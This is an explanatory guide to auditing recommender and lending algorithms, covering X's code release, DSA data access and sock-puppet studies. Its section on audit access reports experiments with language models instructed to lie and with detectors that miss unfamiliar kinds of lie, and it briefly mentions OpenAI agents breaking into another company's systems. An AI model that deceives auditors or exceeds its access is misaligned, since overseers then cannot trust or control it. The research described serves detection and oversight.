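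After ranking, four filters can remove posts that Grok has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. Finally, the system inserts about twenty modules, such as advertisements, among the remaining posts at positions fixed in the code (Class I). One of these modules, a video carousel, depends on a product missing from the release (Class IV).

### Thirteen dead ends

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 missing dependencies on the live path, including Navi itself, the definitions of Grok's labels, the source of the evergreen table and the production values of 30 ranking weights. The release sets all 30 weights to 0.0, which would give every post a base score of zero, so X must load the real values from somewhere else. An auditor could learn from the release which actions the system predicts, but not which of them raise a post's score.

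The audit could answer only part of the question of whether paying X buys attention. In early 2023 the code multiplied the scores of authors with a blue checkmark by 4 for their followers and by 2 for other viewers. Those boosts no longer run in the 2025 version, but Navi still receives the author's checkmark status as an input. It could raise the score, lower it or make no difference. (The EU fined X in December 2025 partly over the checkmark's design, but that decision didn't concern ranking.)

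X has since released newer information about its weights than the zeros. In January 2026, it published a rewritten recommender in a separate repository, which Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that X added working weights and filtering code to that repository on August 13, and that copying a post's link counts 40 times as much as a like. If X really runs the system with these values, an auditor can now inspect the weights fully.

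But the rewrite also moved more of the decision into a learned model. X (2026) says it has removed every hand-designed feature and most of the simple rules, and that a model based on Grok does the "heavy lifting". Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, objects that any preferences are now in the trained model and no longer visible in the source code. In May, X released a miniature version that outsiders can run to test how the parts fit together, but the model that serves the feed may rank the same posts differently.

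### What Grok's labels do to inspectability

In the 2025 release, Grok can attach 13 annotations to each post, including labels for spam, low quality and "slop". This layer is off by default. An auditor can read all of the spam filter's code and still not know what Grok labels as spam, or how many legitimate posts the filter removes.

A label's name is weak evidence of its meaning. Bekavac and Mayer give the example of Meta's AI agent Muse, which receives the message "safety blocklist" when it tries to open certain websites. The list includes nytimes.com, bbc.com and apnews.com.

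One of Grok's annotations marks a post as politically left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, this label doesn't affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found no filter, scoring factor or model input that uses it in the release. However, the system can count how many posts of each kind it served to a viewer and log the counts with that viewer's user ID. The logging is off by default, and the release doesn't show whether X has turned it on or whether another system uses the logs.

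Older classifiers were easier to study. The 2023 release included the training code for an abuse classifier with eight named labels, so a researcher with access to the trained model could have examined how it assigned them. If X disclosed Grok's prompts and weights, an auditor who reran the model on the same post might still get a different label. Bekavac and Mayer conclude that disclosure would not make the decisions reproducible. That may be too pessimistic if the auditor has the exact model version and settings. Even so, the stored label is better evidence than a rerun, because Grok labels a post once and the system reuses that label each time it considers the post.

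### Reasons for withholding

When Twitter open-sourced its recommendation algorithm in 2023, it left out code that it said would endanger users' safety and privacy or help bad actors, as BGR's *Making Good On Elon Musk's Promise, Twitter Open Sources Its Recommendation Algorithm* reports. Spammers who knew the exact threshold of a spam filter could stay just below it. Models trained on users' behaviour may reveal something about those users. Platforms also treat their ranking methods as trade secrets.

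These reasons are stronger for some items than for others. Thirty ranking weights contain no personal data, and X has since published the weights of its newer system. Detailed moderation thresholds are more sensitive, although Narayanan argues in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that platforms can detect manipulation and make their systems more resistant to it. Outsiders can't tell from a release whether an omission was justified. A confidential review by a regulator or an approved researcher could settle that without making the item public.

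### From gaps to requests

A request for "the algorithm" is easy to refuse or to answer with a general description. A dead end gives the auditor something specific to ask for, and under the DSA approved researchers may be able to obtain it. The requests below follow Bekavac and Mayer, with some details added:

| Gap | What to request | Question it would answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking weights | The values in use on stated dates, for each experiment group | Which actions does the platform reward? |
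| Checkmark status in the ranking model | Scores for matched posts with the status switched on and off | Does paying raise a post's rank? |
| Grok's labels | Prompts, definitions, error rates and a sample of stored labels | Why does a post count as spam? |
| Evergreen posts | The selection criteria and a sample of selected posts | Which posts get extra distribution, and who chooses them? |
| Political labels | The logging setting and a list of systems that receive the logs | Does the platform use the labels for advertising or profiling? |

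The request about checkmarks is for a test result, not the model, so X could run the test itself and keep the model secret, though the auditor should choose the posts and watch the test. Bekavac and Mayer also want platforms to mark which pipelines are live and to number their releases to match the running system, so that auditors don't waste time on abandoned code.

### Signs that a map is incomplete

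The clearest sign that a map of the system is incomplete or out of date is an outcome that the map rules out. For example, the main ranking pipeline in X's 2025 release drops every post older than 48 hours. If a viewer found a week-old video in the For You feed, either it arrived by another route, perhaps the video carousel, or X has changed the rule. Auditors can look for such cases by listing outcomes that should never happen and checking real feeds or loan files for them.

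Mismatched totals are another warning. If a dealer's software sent out 1,000 applications and the lenders received 940, some unmapped component or person stopped 60 of them. Default values that would make a system useless, such as 30 weights of zero, also mean that something is missing. A lending map is also incomplete if it leaves out staff who are allowed to override the model.

A map can also be out of date. In March 2023 Elon Musk, X's owner, said the company would update the algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, but the repository that Bekavac and Mayer audited had only two substantive updates after its first release. Even a current release may differ from the code on X's servers. In July 2026 Musk promised to publish all of X's code and to invite outside reviewers to check that the running system matches it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Until someone does, an auditor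 should date every finding and attribute it to the released code rather than to the feed users see.

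## Obtain access, data and computing power

The ranking weights and stored labels missing from X's release exist only on X's servers, so an auditor needs X's consent or a legal right to see them. Outsiders can collect a good deal of other evidence without either.

### Evidence that outsiders can collect

The simplest source is an application programming interface (API), a service through which a program can request data such as public posts and their like counts. Free APIs have become scarce. X withdrew its free research API in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a popular tool for following public posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). The DSA has added some free sources, including a public database of platforms' moderation decisions. An API typically provides what people posted, but not who saw it or why the system ranked it where it did.

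Scraping lets the auditor record the order of items on the screen without depending on the company to select the data. However, the platform can detect and block a scraping script, and pages collected without logging in may differ greatly from a personalised feed.

In a data donation, volunteers provide data that a script would miss by exporting their own histories or installing a browser extension that records what they see. This is the best evidence outsiders can get of what real people were shown, though volunteers are rarely typical users and their records may include messages from friends who never agreed to take part. Platforms have also resisted data donation. In 2021, Facebook shut down the accounts of New York University researchers whose extension collected political advertisements from volunteers.

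A negotiated partnership can provide internal data, but the company decides what to hand over. Facebook gave academics a large dataset about shared links through a programme called Social Science One, then admitted in 2021 that it had left out about half of its US users. Before using such a dataset, an auditor should compare its totals with figures from another source. Michael Wagner, the independent observer of a later collaboration on the 2020 US election, called its arrangement "independence by permission". Outside academics had the final say over the papers, but Meta's staff handled the raw data.

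### What regulators can demand

Each EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, a national regulator that helps to enforce the DSA. The European Commission and the coordinator in the country where a platform is established can demand any data they need to check compliance, as Bulgaria's Communications Regulation Commission explains in *Technical conditions and procedures*.

The Commission's case against TikTok shows how far such an investigation can go into a recommender's design. On 6 November 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that the "For You" feed breaches the DSA through a "rabbit hole" effect, in which the more a user interacts with one type of video, the more of it the feed supplies, even if the subject is sadness, isolation or body image (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). TikTok had identified some of these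 problems in its own risk assessments, but the investigators concluded that it had neither analysed them properly nor set adequate safeguards (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). Officials told reporters that EU regulators had never before directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender.

Users can mark a TikTok video "not interested", but the European Commission found that this has too little effect because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time and interactions. According to *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), by the German digital-rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, the Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time as a signal, give more weight to stated preferences and test the algorithm regularly. The announcement doesn't specify what the tests should measure. TikTok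 can still contest the finding. If the Commission confirms it, the fine could reach 6% of global annual revenue, or roughly €10 billion by the Zentrum's estimate.

The Commission opened the case in February 2024, so the preliminary finding took nearly three years. A regulator also chooses what to investigate. An affected person or an outside researcher can suggest a question but can't make the regulator pursue it.

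The DSA doesn't cover lenders. US law gives the CFPB power to examine large credit bureaus and large banks, so it is one of the few bodies that can compare a bureau's list of wrong scores with the lenders' decisions.

### Public data and the fine on X

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two routes of their own to platform data. Since 2023, Article 40(12) has required the largest platforms and search engines to give eligible researchers access to data already public on the service, without undue delay and in real time where possible. Researchers apply directly to the platform.

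On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first penalty under the DSA. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists a deceptive blue checkmark and an opaque advertising archive among the breaches. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) reports that €40 million of the fine was for obstructing researchers, based on a copy of the decision that Republicans in the US Congress had published.

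The Commission had obtained X's internal documents. For five months after the duty took effect, X had no defined procedure for assessing applications for access and approved none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. X told the Commission that three employees worked on the requests part-time. The access it granted matched a subscription anyone could buy for $5,000 a month.

The decision also sets out the Commission's view of who may use Article 40(12). Access must be free. Researchers do not need a university post or an address in the EU, as long as they study risks to the EU. They may study how people use the platform as well as how the company designed it. X had 90 working days to correct its treatment of researchers, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

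Bruns (2026) reports in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* on a lecture by the data researcher Katrin Weller, who said that platforms still disagree about which data count as public. In another conference report, Bruns notes that X rejects about three quarters of applications, while TikTok has approved about three quarters. But a high approval rate doesn't guarantee good data. Researchers have complained that TikTok's research API is incomplete and full of bugs, and the European Commission issued preliminary findings about access to TikTok's public data in October 2025.

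### An Article 40(4) application, step by step

Article 40(4) opens data that the public can't see, such as ranking signals, moderation records or the results of A/B tests, in which a platform shows two versions of a feature to randomly chosen users. It came fully into effect in October 2025. An application goes through eight steps:

1. Check that the route applies. The service must have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population, and the Commission must have designated it. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT (as a search engine), Reddit and Roblox, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*. The research must concern a systemic risk in the EU, and the applicant must first consider whether public data would be enough.
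2. Find out which data exist. Platforms have to publish catalogues of their data, but Weller described these as superficial. Gaps in released code, such as the 13 dead ends in X's repository, can supply better clues.
3. Prepare the evidence. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, the Irish media regulator's guide, summarises seven requirements: membership of a research organisation, independence from commercial interests, disclosure of funding, adequate data protection, data and time frames that the research really needs, a purpose connected to systemic risk, and a promise to publish the results free of charge.
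4. Submit everything through the EU's online portal, either to the coordinator in the researcher's own country or to the one where the platform is established. The home coordinator gives only an opinion. The platform's coordinator decides, and for most large platforms that is the Irish regulator.
5. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" for the data. Irish law then obliges the platform to provide them, under a clause in the Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009).
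6. Wait for objections. The platform has 15 days to ask for a change, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information. It must also propose another way to provide access, as the text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA* specifies. Mediation may follow.
7. Sign an access agreement and analyse the data under its terms. The regulator keeps checking compliance and can withdraw access at any time, according to the law firm guide Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*.
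8. Publish the results without exposing personal or confidential information.

Narrow requests are more likely to satisfy the rule about necessity. A request for TikTok's complete recommendation logs would be hard to justify. An auditor who wants to compare viewing time with stated preferences could instead ask for both signals, and the videos shown afterwards, for a random sample of 10,000 accounts over 30 days, with names removed.

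Auditors must submit a separate application for each platform. To follow a video from TikTok to Instagram and YouTube, an auditor would need three approved applications, and even then might be unable to match a user's accounts across the services. The procedure therefore suits an audit of one company much better than a study of how several companies' systems interact.

### Forty-nine requests and a refusal

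Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (European Commission, 2026). Most sought data from social media platforms. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that a Commission official said the next day that nobody had obtained any data. In mid-September, Weller said that coordinators had still not approved any Article 40(4) applications. Some had failed and others were under review, but there is no complete public count of refusals.

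Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe one refused application in detail in *If at first you don’t succeed*. They wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams may have boosted candidates on TikTok in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They and a colleague applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. They asked for posts, reshares outside the platform, reported content and TikTok's internal moderation guidelines. The Irish regulator refused on 19 February 2026, about 80 working days later.

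The application failed on five of seven points, including justification of the data, security and independence from commercial interests. The applicants worked full-time at Dutch universities, but the application failed to establish that they were researchers because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. The applicants had sent the application to the Dutch coordinator and expected Dutch administrative law to apply, but Irish law governed the decision.

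Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame their own preparation, and they advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. This advice is sensible but easier to follow at wealthy institutions. If two professors need such a team to prove their academic status, the process will also exclude many capable auditors who don't have one. An auditor with a deadline should treat Article 40(4) as a possible later source of data and design a study that can succeed without it.

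### Britain, the United States and the law on scraping

British researchers currently have no equivalent right. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers create one by regulation, but in September 2026 Boutopoulou, the lead author of a report for a publicly funded taskforce, was still arguing for better access. Meta had just agreed to default time limits for American teenagers as part of a legal settlement, and the UK government expected similar protections for British teenagers. Without data, outsiders can't establish whether such limits work. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, can demand information from platforms under the Online Safety Act 2023, but only for its own work.

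The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 40. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill that would create one, has been before Congress in various forms since 2021. American auditors therefore rely heavily on scraping and volunteers.

US scraping law has become more favourable to researchers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, and researchers long feared that breaking a website's terms of service might count. Christian Sandvig, whose 2014 paper set out the five audit designs, sued over this with other researchers, and in 2020 a federal judge concluded that breaking terms of service is not by itself a crime under the Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly. An appeals court then held in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022) that scraping pages open to everyone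 probably doesn't violate it.

The risk of a civil lawsuit remains. Later in 2022 a trial court found that hiQ, a data company, had broken its contract with LinkedIn by scraping the site and by having contractors use fake profiles. Sock puppets are also fake profiles, so a contract claim is probably a bigger danger than prosecution for an American auditor who uses them.

In the UK, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 also criminalises unauthorised access, and how it applies to public web pages is less settled. But copyright law allows people with lawful access to a work to copy it for computer analysis in non-commercial research, and a contract can't remove that right.

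EU researchers have the strongest position on paper. In the X decision, the Commission held that a contractual ban on independent access is "in direct contradiction with Art. 40.12". Eligible researchers may therefore scrape public data without asking first, but they must protect any personal data they collect. If the platform blocks them, they may have to prove their eligibility to get the block lifted. This is the Commission's interpretation, and it doesn't protect someone who scrapes to study a risk outside the EU.

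### Companies' objections and the safeguards

Companies resist granting access by citing trade secrets, privacy and the risk of gaming, the same reasons platforms give for withholding code. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that they also fear "fishing expeditions", broad requests with no clear research question. Researchers reply that nobody can specify in advance exactly which data will reveal a poorly understood risk.

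The privacy objection is reasonable, since a viewing history can reveal someone's illness or politics. But Weller pointed out that platforms which call researchers careless with sensitive data also sell data. Trade secrets are a better reason to control access than to refuse it, because an auditor can often answer the audit's question without taking secret information away.

A secure room or server lets an auditor analyse data without being able to copy them. A reviewer checks the results before they leave, and might remove any count based on fewer than ten people. EDMO (2024), the European Digital Media Observatory, tested this kind of arrangement in a pilot of Article 40 access and concluded that the way platforms provide data matters as much as the vetting of researchers. Contracts can add penalties for identifying users or passing on data. A delay may be enough to prevent people from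 gaming the algorithm, because last year's spam threshold is of little use to a spammer if the platform has since changed it.

Confidentiality terms can also weaken an audit. When outside researchers investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems in 2026, they had six days to answer seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites the case as evidence that even serious incidents don't guarantee adequate access. An auditor should try to have a third party, rather than the company, decide which findings are confidential. Goanta and Iamnitchi point out that if only the research team may see the data, other scientists can't check the result. Letting reviewers rerun the analysis on the secure server would partly solve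 this.

### How much access is enough

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper and colleagues argue that a serious audit requires more than querying the model. With a model's weights, an auditor can calculate which small changes to an input are most likely to make the model fail, which is much more efficient than guessing. The auditor can also retrain the model slightly to see whether a suppressed behaviour returns, or look for concepts in its internal computations. Documents and staff can help the auditor decide which faults to test for. The paper proposes secure facilities and legal controls so that auditors can work without leaking the model.

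*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues for starting with black-box access. The same queries work on different companies' models and still work after a company retrains its model. They cost little and expose no code. The paper accepts that queries can't reveal a developer's intentions or working practices. It also argues that auditors can definitively attribute black-box evidence to the system, but this is true only if the company returns the system's own answers.

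Goyal and colleagues, who include an author of that paper, replaced the general argument with experiments. They varied three resources together:

- Access ranged from the model's final answer, through its numerical confidence in that answer, to its hidden layers. These are the successive stages of calculation between input and output, and the researchers revealed them one at a time, starting nearest the output.
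- Data meant the number of queries or transcripts the auditor had.
- Computing power meant the size of the auditor's own detector, a small neural network, measured by its number of adjustable parameters.

For each combination, the researchers trained a detector and measured how well it did the audit. They then drew curves through combinations that performed equally well. A curve can show, for example, how many extra queries would compensate for losing access to a hidden layer. If no number of queries would, the auditor has to insist on that access.

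### Measuring a detector with AUROC

Two of the three experiments use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simple meaning. Pick one lie and one honest reply at random and ask the detector to score how suspicious each is. AUROC is the probability that the lie gets the higher score, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{lie}} > s_{\text{honest}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{lie}} = s_{\text{honest}}).$$

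Suppose a detector scores three lies at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two honest replies at 0.5 and 0.2. The lie scores higher in five of the six possible pairings of a lie with an honest reply, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. A detector that catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 10% of honest replies can have an AUROC of 0.90. If 100 out of 10,000 replies are lies, it flags 90 lies and 990 honest replies, so only about 8% of its alarms are correct.

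### Three audits compared

In the first experiment, Goyal and colleagues estimated a demographic parity gap, here the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. They trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data and gave the detector between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. Larger detectors reduced the average error by 2 to 10 percentage points. More queries reduced it by 4 to 10 points, unless the detector was too small. Access to internals reduced it by only 1 to 3 points.

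This makes sense because the gap describes the model's outputs. If a model approves half of each group and the auditor simply averages 50 answers per group, the estimated gap has a standard error of 10 percentage points. With 5,000 answers per group, the standard error falls to 1 point. A lender that allows 10,000 queries gives the auditor most of what this question requires, even if it refuses to open its model.

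The second experiment tested whether an auditor can catch a company that falsifies its answers. The auditor submits one applicant's details, and the company returns the model's response to a similar applicant who gets the opposite decision. Across 1,500 small classifiers, detectors that saw only the decision had an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than chance, regardless of the number of queries or the detector's size. On average, the model's confidence score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05, bringing the average to only about 0.69. When detectors saw more than the decision, more queries helped up to roughly 100 per model, but larger detectors rarely helped.

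The layer nearest the input probably helps because it retains details of the applicant that later layers discard, which makes a mismatch easier to see. A company could also try to forge the internals, though this is harder than changing a yes to a no. An auditor without access to the internals could instead collect real decisions from customers and check whether the company gives the same answers in the audit. The experiment didn't test this defence.

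The third experiment looked for lies by four language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. The models judged whether statements were true, and some had instructions to deceive. The detector saw the question and the reply but not the instructions. Results averaged across the models were:

| What the detector had | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layer | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.92 |
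| 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.98 |

The layer nearest the output was the useful one. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less, and with 3,000 transcripts, a detector 25 times larger added at most 0.035. These figures are averages, and results differed between models. Detectors given just the reply text reached 0.91 on Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral, where extra transcripts could make up for the missing layers.

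The detectors did much worse on kinds of lie that were absent from their training. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new setting, where a model under pressure chose a different answer from the one it gave in neutral conditions, detectors scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral. More transcripts or deeper access sometimes made the results worse. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the detectors had partly learned to recognise the effect of an instruction to lie. An auditor who reports 0.99 should therefore name the kind of lie tested, since the figure may not apply to others.

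### Limits of the experiments

These results support Casper and colleagues on deception and falsified answers, but not on fairness gaps. An auditor measuring a fairness gap would be worse off accepting a limit of 50 queries in exchange for the model's weights, because access to internals is a poor substitute for queries on that question.

The exact exchange rates shouldn't go into a law or a contract. The classifiers in the first two experiments had five inputs and learned from artificial data, whereas a lender's model may use hundreds of correlated attributes. The researchers trained the fairness detector on 1,155 models whose true gaps they knew, but an auditor of one lender has only one model and doesn't know its gap. The curves also show whichever of 64 runs did best on the test data, and an auditor couldn't identify that run in advance. However, a cleverer method might do better with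 the same resources.

The experiments also tested each model on its own, without a second lender, a credit bureau, an advertising auction or users whose behaviour changes the data. An auditor with complete access to one lender's model still can't tell whether an applicant it refuses will get a loan elsewhere. For such questions, records from several firms are more useful than access to another hidden layer of one firm's model.

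The table below gives the least access that is likely to answer some common audit questions.

| Audit question | Least access likely to answer it | Possible route |
|---|---|---|
| Does one lender's model approve two groups at different rates? | Black-box access with thousands of queries | Agreement with the lender, or a regulator's order |
| What does a platform show to real users? | Viewing records from a varied group of users | Data donation, or Article 40(4) for a random sample |
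| Why does viewing time outweigh "not interested"? | Ranking weights and the signals that enter the model | Article 40(4) or a regulator's order |
| Does the company answer audit queries honestly? | Model internals, or real decisions collected independently | Secure access, or customers' records |
| Which component produced a wrong credit score? | Outside-the-box access to code, release records and the data at each step | A regulator's order |
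| Does a language model lie in a known way? | One hidden layer and labelled examples of that kind of lie | Secure access, or a model with public weights |
| Did the company know about a risk and ignore it? | Internal documents and interviews with staff | A regulator's order |
| Do several lenders refuse the same people? | Decision records from all the lenders, matched by applicant | A regulator with power over all of them, or applicants' own records |

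## Test a recommender from outside

To audit a recommender with black-box access, an auditor compares what the system shows to accounts that differ in one known respect. Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, did this to check whether TikTok obeys the DSA's ban on showing minors advertisements based on profiling, meaning the use of personal data to predict someone's interests. Their audit illustrates the usual steps:

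1. Fix the question and its definitions. The DSA counts a video as an advertisement only if someone pays the platform to promote it, so a video for which a brand pays an influencer directly doesn't count. The auditors therefore separated "formal" advertisements from commercial videos that creators had labelled ("disclosed") or left unlabelled ("undisclosed").
2. Build matched accounts. Each pair had one user aged 16 or 17 and one aged 20 or 21, with the same gender, interest and country (Germany). TikTok learned their ages only from the date of birth given at registration.
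3. Train the accounts. Each one spent a day searching for its topic, such as beauty or gaming. It watched matching videos to the end, liked them and bookmarked them.
4. Record everything the platform shows, including videos the account skips. Each pair browsed simultaneously for an hour a day over ten days in December 2025, so any passing trend affected both accounts.
5. Classify the items and check the classifier. An AI model examined three frames from each video. Two people separately checked its labels on 113 videos and agreed with it about the type of advertising in 90% and 88% of cases.
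6. Compare the results with a baseline. A beauty fan would see some beauty advertisements anyway, so the auditors subtracted the share that accounts of the same age with other interests saw.
7. Repeat the test with new accounts on other dates. Solarova and colleagues plan to do this.

### Six accounts on TikTok

The six accounts in the final analysis received 7,095 videos, of which 1,346 were commercial. The table shows how many of these matched the account's interest.

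| Account | Formal advertisements that matched | Other commercial videos that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty, minor | 1 of 21 | 136 of 148 |
| Beauty, adult | 2 of 6 | 154 of 240 |
| Fitness, minor | 0 of 0 | 40 of 45 |
| Fitness, adult | 58 of 301 | 214 of 233 |
| Gaming, minor | 3 of 7 | 41 of 44 |
| Gaming, adult | 49 of 208 | 82 of 93 |

Solarova and colleagues conclude that TikTok's formal advertising complies with the ban. TikTok clearly showed minors fewer formal advertisements (28, compared with 515 for adults), but 28 are too few to rule out profiling. On the gaming account, 3 of 7 advertisements matched, compared with 2 of 21 on the other minors' accounts. That difference is significant under the paper's own test, but an exact test on the same counts gives a p-value of about 0.08.

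The other commercial videos matched minors' interests 84 to 93 percentage points more often than the baseline. But the accounts had liked and bookmarked every video on their topic, so the recommender would probably have sent them more such videos whether or not a brand had paid the creator. Adults' feeds had a similar pattern. The audit therefore shows that TikTok personalises hidden advertising for minors just as it personalises other videos, but not that it singles minors out. That personalisation is enough to support the authors' case for a wider legal definition.

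The statistical tests also treated every advertisement as separate evidence, although 148 of them came from a single account.

### How many accounts are enough

Suppose an auditor wants to detect a rise from 10% to 12% in the share of recommendations that promote diets. The usual standard is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. If every recommendation were independent, each group would need

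$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.12 \times 0.88\,]}{(0.12-0.10)^2} \approx 3{,}800.$$

Recommendations to one account resemble each other, so each adds less information than an independent one. The within-account correlation $\rho$ measures this resemblance, from 0 (no more alike than recommendations to different accounts) to 1 (all the same). With $m$ recommendations per account, the auditor must multiply the sample by

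$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With 50 recommendations per account and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9. Each group then needs about 22,600 recommendations, or roughly 450 accounts.

Running each account for longer hardly reduces the number of accounts needed. With 200 recommendations per account, each group still needs about 400 accounts, and recording more recommendations cannot bring that below about 380. An auditor with only 20 accounts per group and 50 recommendations per account can reliably detect a rise from 10% to about 21%, but not a much smaller one.

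The auditor can estimate the correlation from a pilot with several identical accounts. Detecting differences as large as those in TikTok's undisclosed advertising doesn't require hundreds of accounts, but the auditor needs more than one per group to measure how much identical accounts differ by chance.

### Separating taste from the recommender's push

If an account follows YouTube's recommendations and ends up watching extreme videos, the recommender isn't necessarily responsible, because a person with the same history might have chosen equally extreme videos on their own. Data on real viewers has the opposite weakness, since it often records what people watched but not what the platform offered them.

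*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) combined the two kinds of evidence. It used the viewing histories of 125 people from a US panel, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each person, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from that person's history. One account then watched the next 60 videos in the history, while the other three followed YouTube's suggestions. Of these three, one always took the top suggestion in the sidebar, one picked from the sidebar at random, and one picked from the homepage at random.

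On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the account that copied the person. The gap was small for centrist viewers and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. This is good evidence against the claim that YouTube's recommendations were pushing such viewers further right at the time.

However, Hosseinmardi and colleagues go further and attribute the gap to the viewer's own preference. The histories came from people using YouTube with its recommender on, so if years of recommendations had already changed someone's taste, this method would count the change as part of that taste. The method compares following recommendations blindly with using YouTube as that person did, rather than comparing YouTube with and without a recommender.

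In another experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right suggestions almost vanished from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90. An auditor should therefore record each part of the interface separately. The experiments covered only desktop viewing, compressed months of activity into two or three days, and gave every video on a channel the same political score.

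### A question from Kyrgyz parents

Parents in Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, worried that YouTube was leading their children to speak Russian instead of Kyrgyz. In *Empire Amplifier*, Escher, Yrysov and colleagues (2026) investigated this worry with three sock puppet experiments. Students in Bishkek labelled the language of all 10,741 videos by hand because no available software could do it reliably for Kyrgyz.

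In the first experiment, researchers opened YouTube's homepage 232 times each in Bishkek and Kochkor, a village where people rarely speak Russian. New users in Bishkek got about as many Russian videos as Kyrgyz ones. Those in Kochkor got slightly more Russian videos than Kyrgyz ones, but the difference could be due to chance.

The search experiment used 144 popular terms, each in its original form and translated into Kyrgyz and Russian. Children's terms returned more Russian videos than adults' terms did, and far fewer Kyrgyz ones. Some words, such as "Minecraft", look the same in both languages. For these, the odds of a Russian result were 4.8 times the odds of a Kyrgyz one.

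In the browsing experiment, the sock puppets watched ten videos to signal an interest and then browsed for eight steps. Those that had watched Kyrgyz children's videos initially got more recommendations in Kyrgyz than in any other language. By the eighth step, English videos and videos without words each outnumbered Kyrgyz ones. Sock puppets that had watched Kyrgyz videos for adults kept getting mostly Kyrgyz recommendations.

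These results support the parents' complaint that YouTube serves Kyrgyz-speaking children poorly. The searches are stronger evidence than the browsing test for the paper's broader claim that YouTube amplifies Russian content, because in the browsing test English and wordless videos displaced Kyrgyz ones. The audit does not establish the cause. Escher and colleagues found over 1,300 hours of Kyrgyz children's videos on just two channels, so YouTube had more Kyrgyz videos to recommend, but its algorithm may favour videos that are popular across many countries.

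The researchers also tested a remedy that parents can use without any change by YouTube. When a sock puppet imitated a Kyrgyz-speaking adult before imitating a child on the same device, it got more Kyrgyz recommendations at every step, even when the child it imitated watched Russian videos.

### AI agents as users

Most sock puppets follow simple rules, such as liking every video about makeup. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) instead had a language model, GPT-4o, decide how each account on X would respond to each post. They wrote 14 personas based on US census data and a survey of political attitudes, and gave each persona 80 accounts. All of a persona's accounts had the same instructions, but some showed X a different age, gender or location. Any systematic difference between their feeds must then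 come from X's response to those details.

The 1,120 accounts ran from 5 to 28 November 2024, around the US presidential election, and received over 200,000 posts. Each account alternated between X's algorithmic "For You" feed and its chronological "Following" feed.

| Type of post | Share of Following feed | Relative change in For You feed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39% (+14% to +70%) |
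| Polarising | 14.0% | +32% (+24% to +42%) |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23% (+16% to +32%) |
| Political | 38.0% | +14% (+9% to +20%) |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6% (−15% to +2%) |

The percentages in the last column are relative, so a 39% increase in toxic posts means a rise from 3.9% to about 5.4% of the feed. Toxic posts increased by 80% for left-leaning personas but did not clearly change for right-leaning ones. The intervals are wide for 200,000 posts because Morosini and colleagues calculated them by resampling the 14 personas, which properly accounts for accounts with the same instructions being similar.

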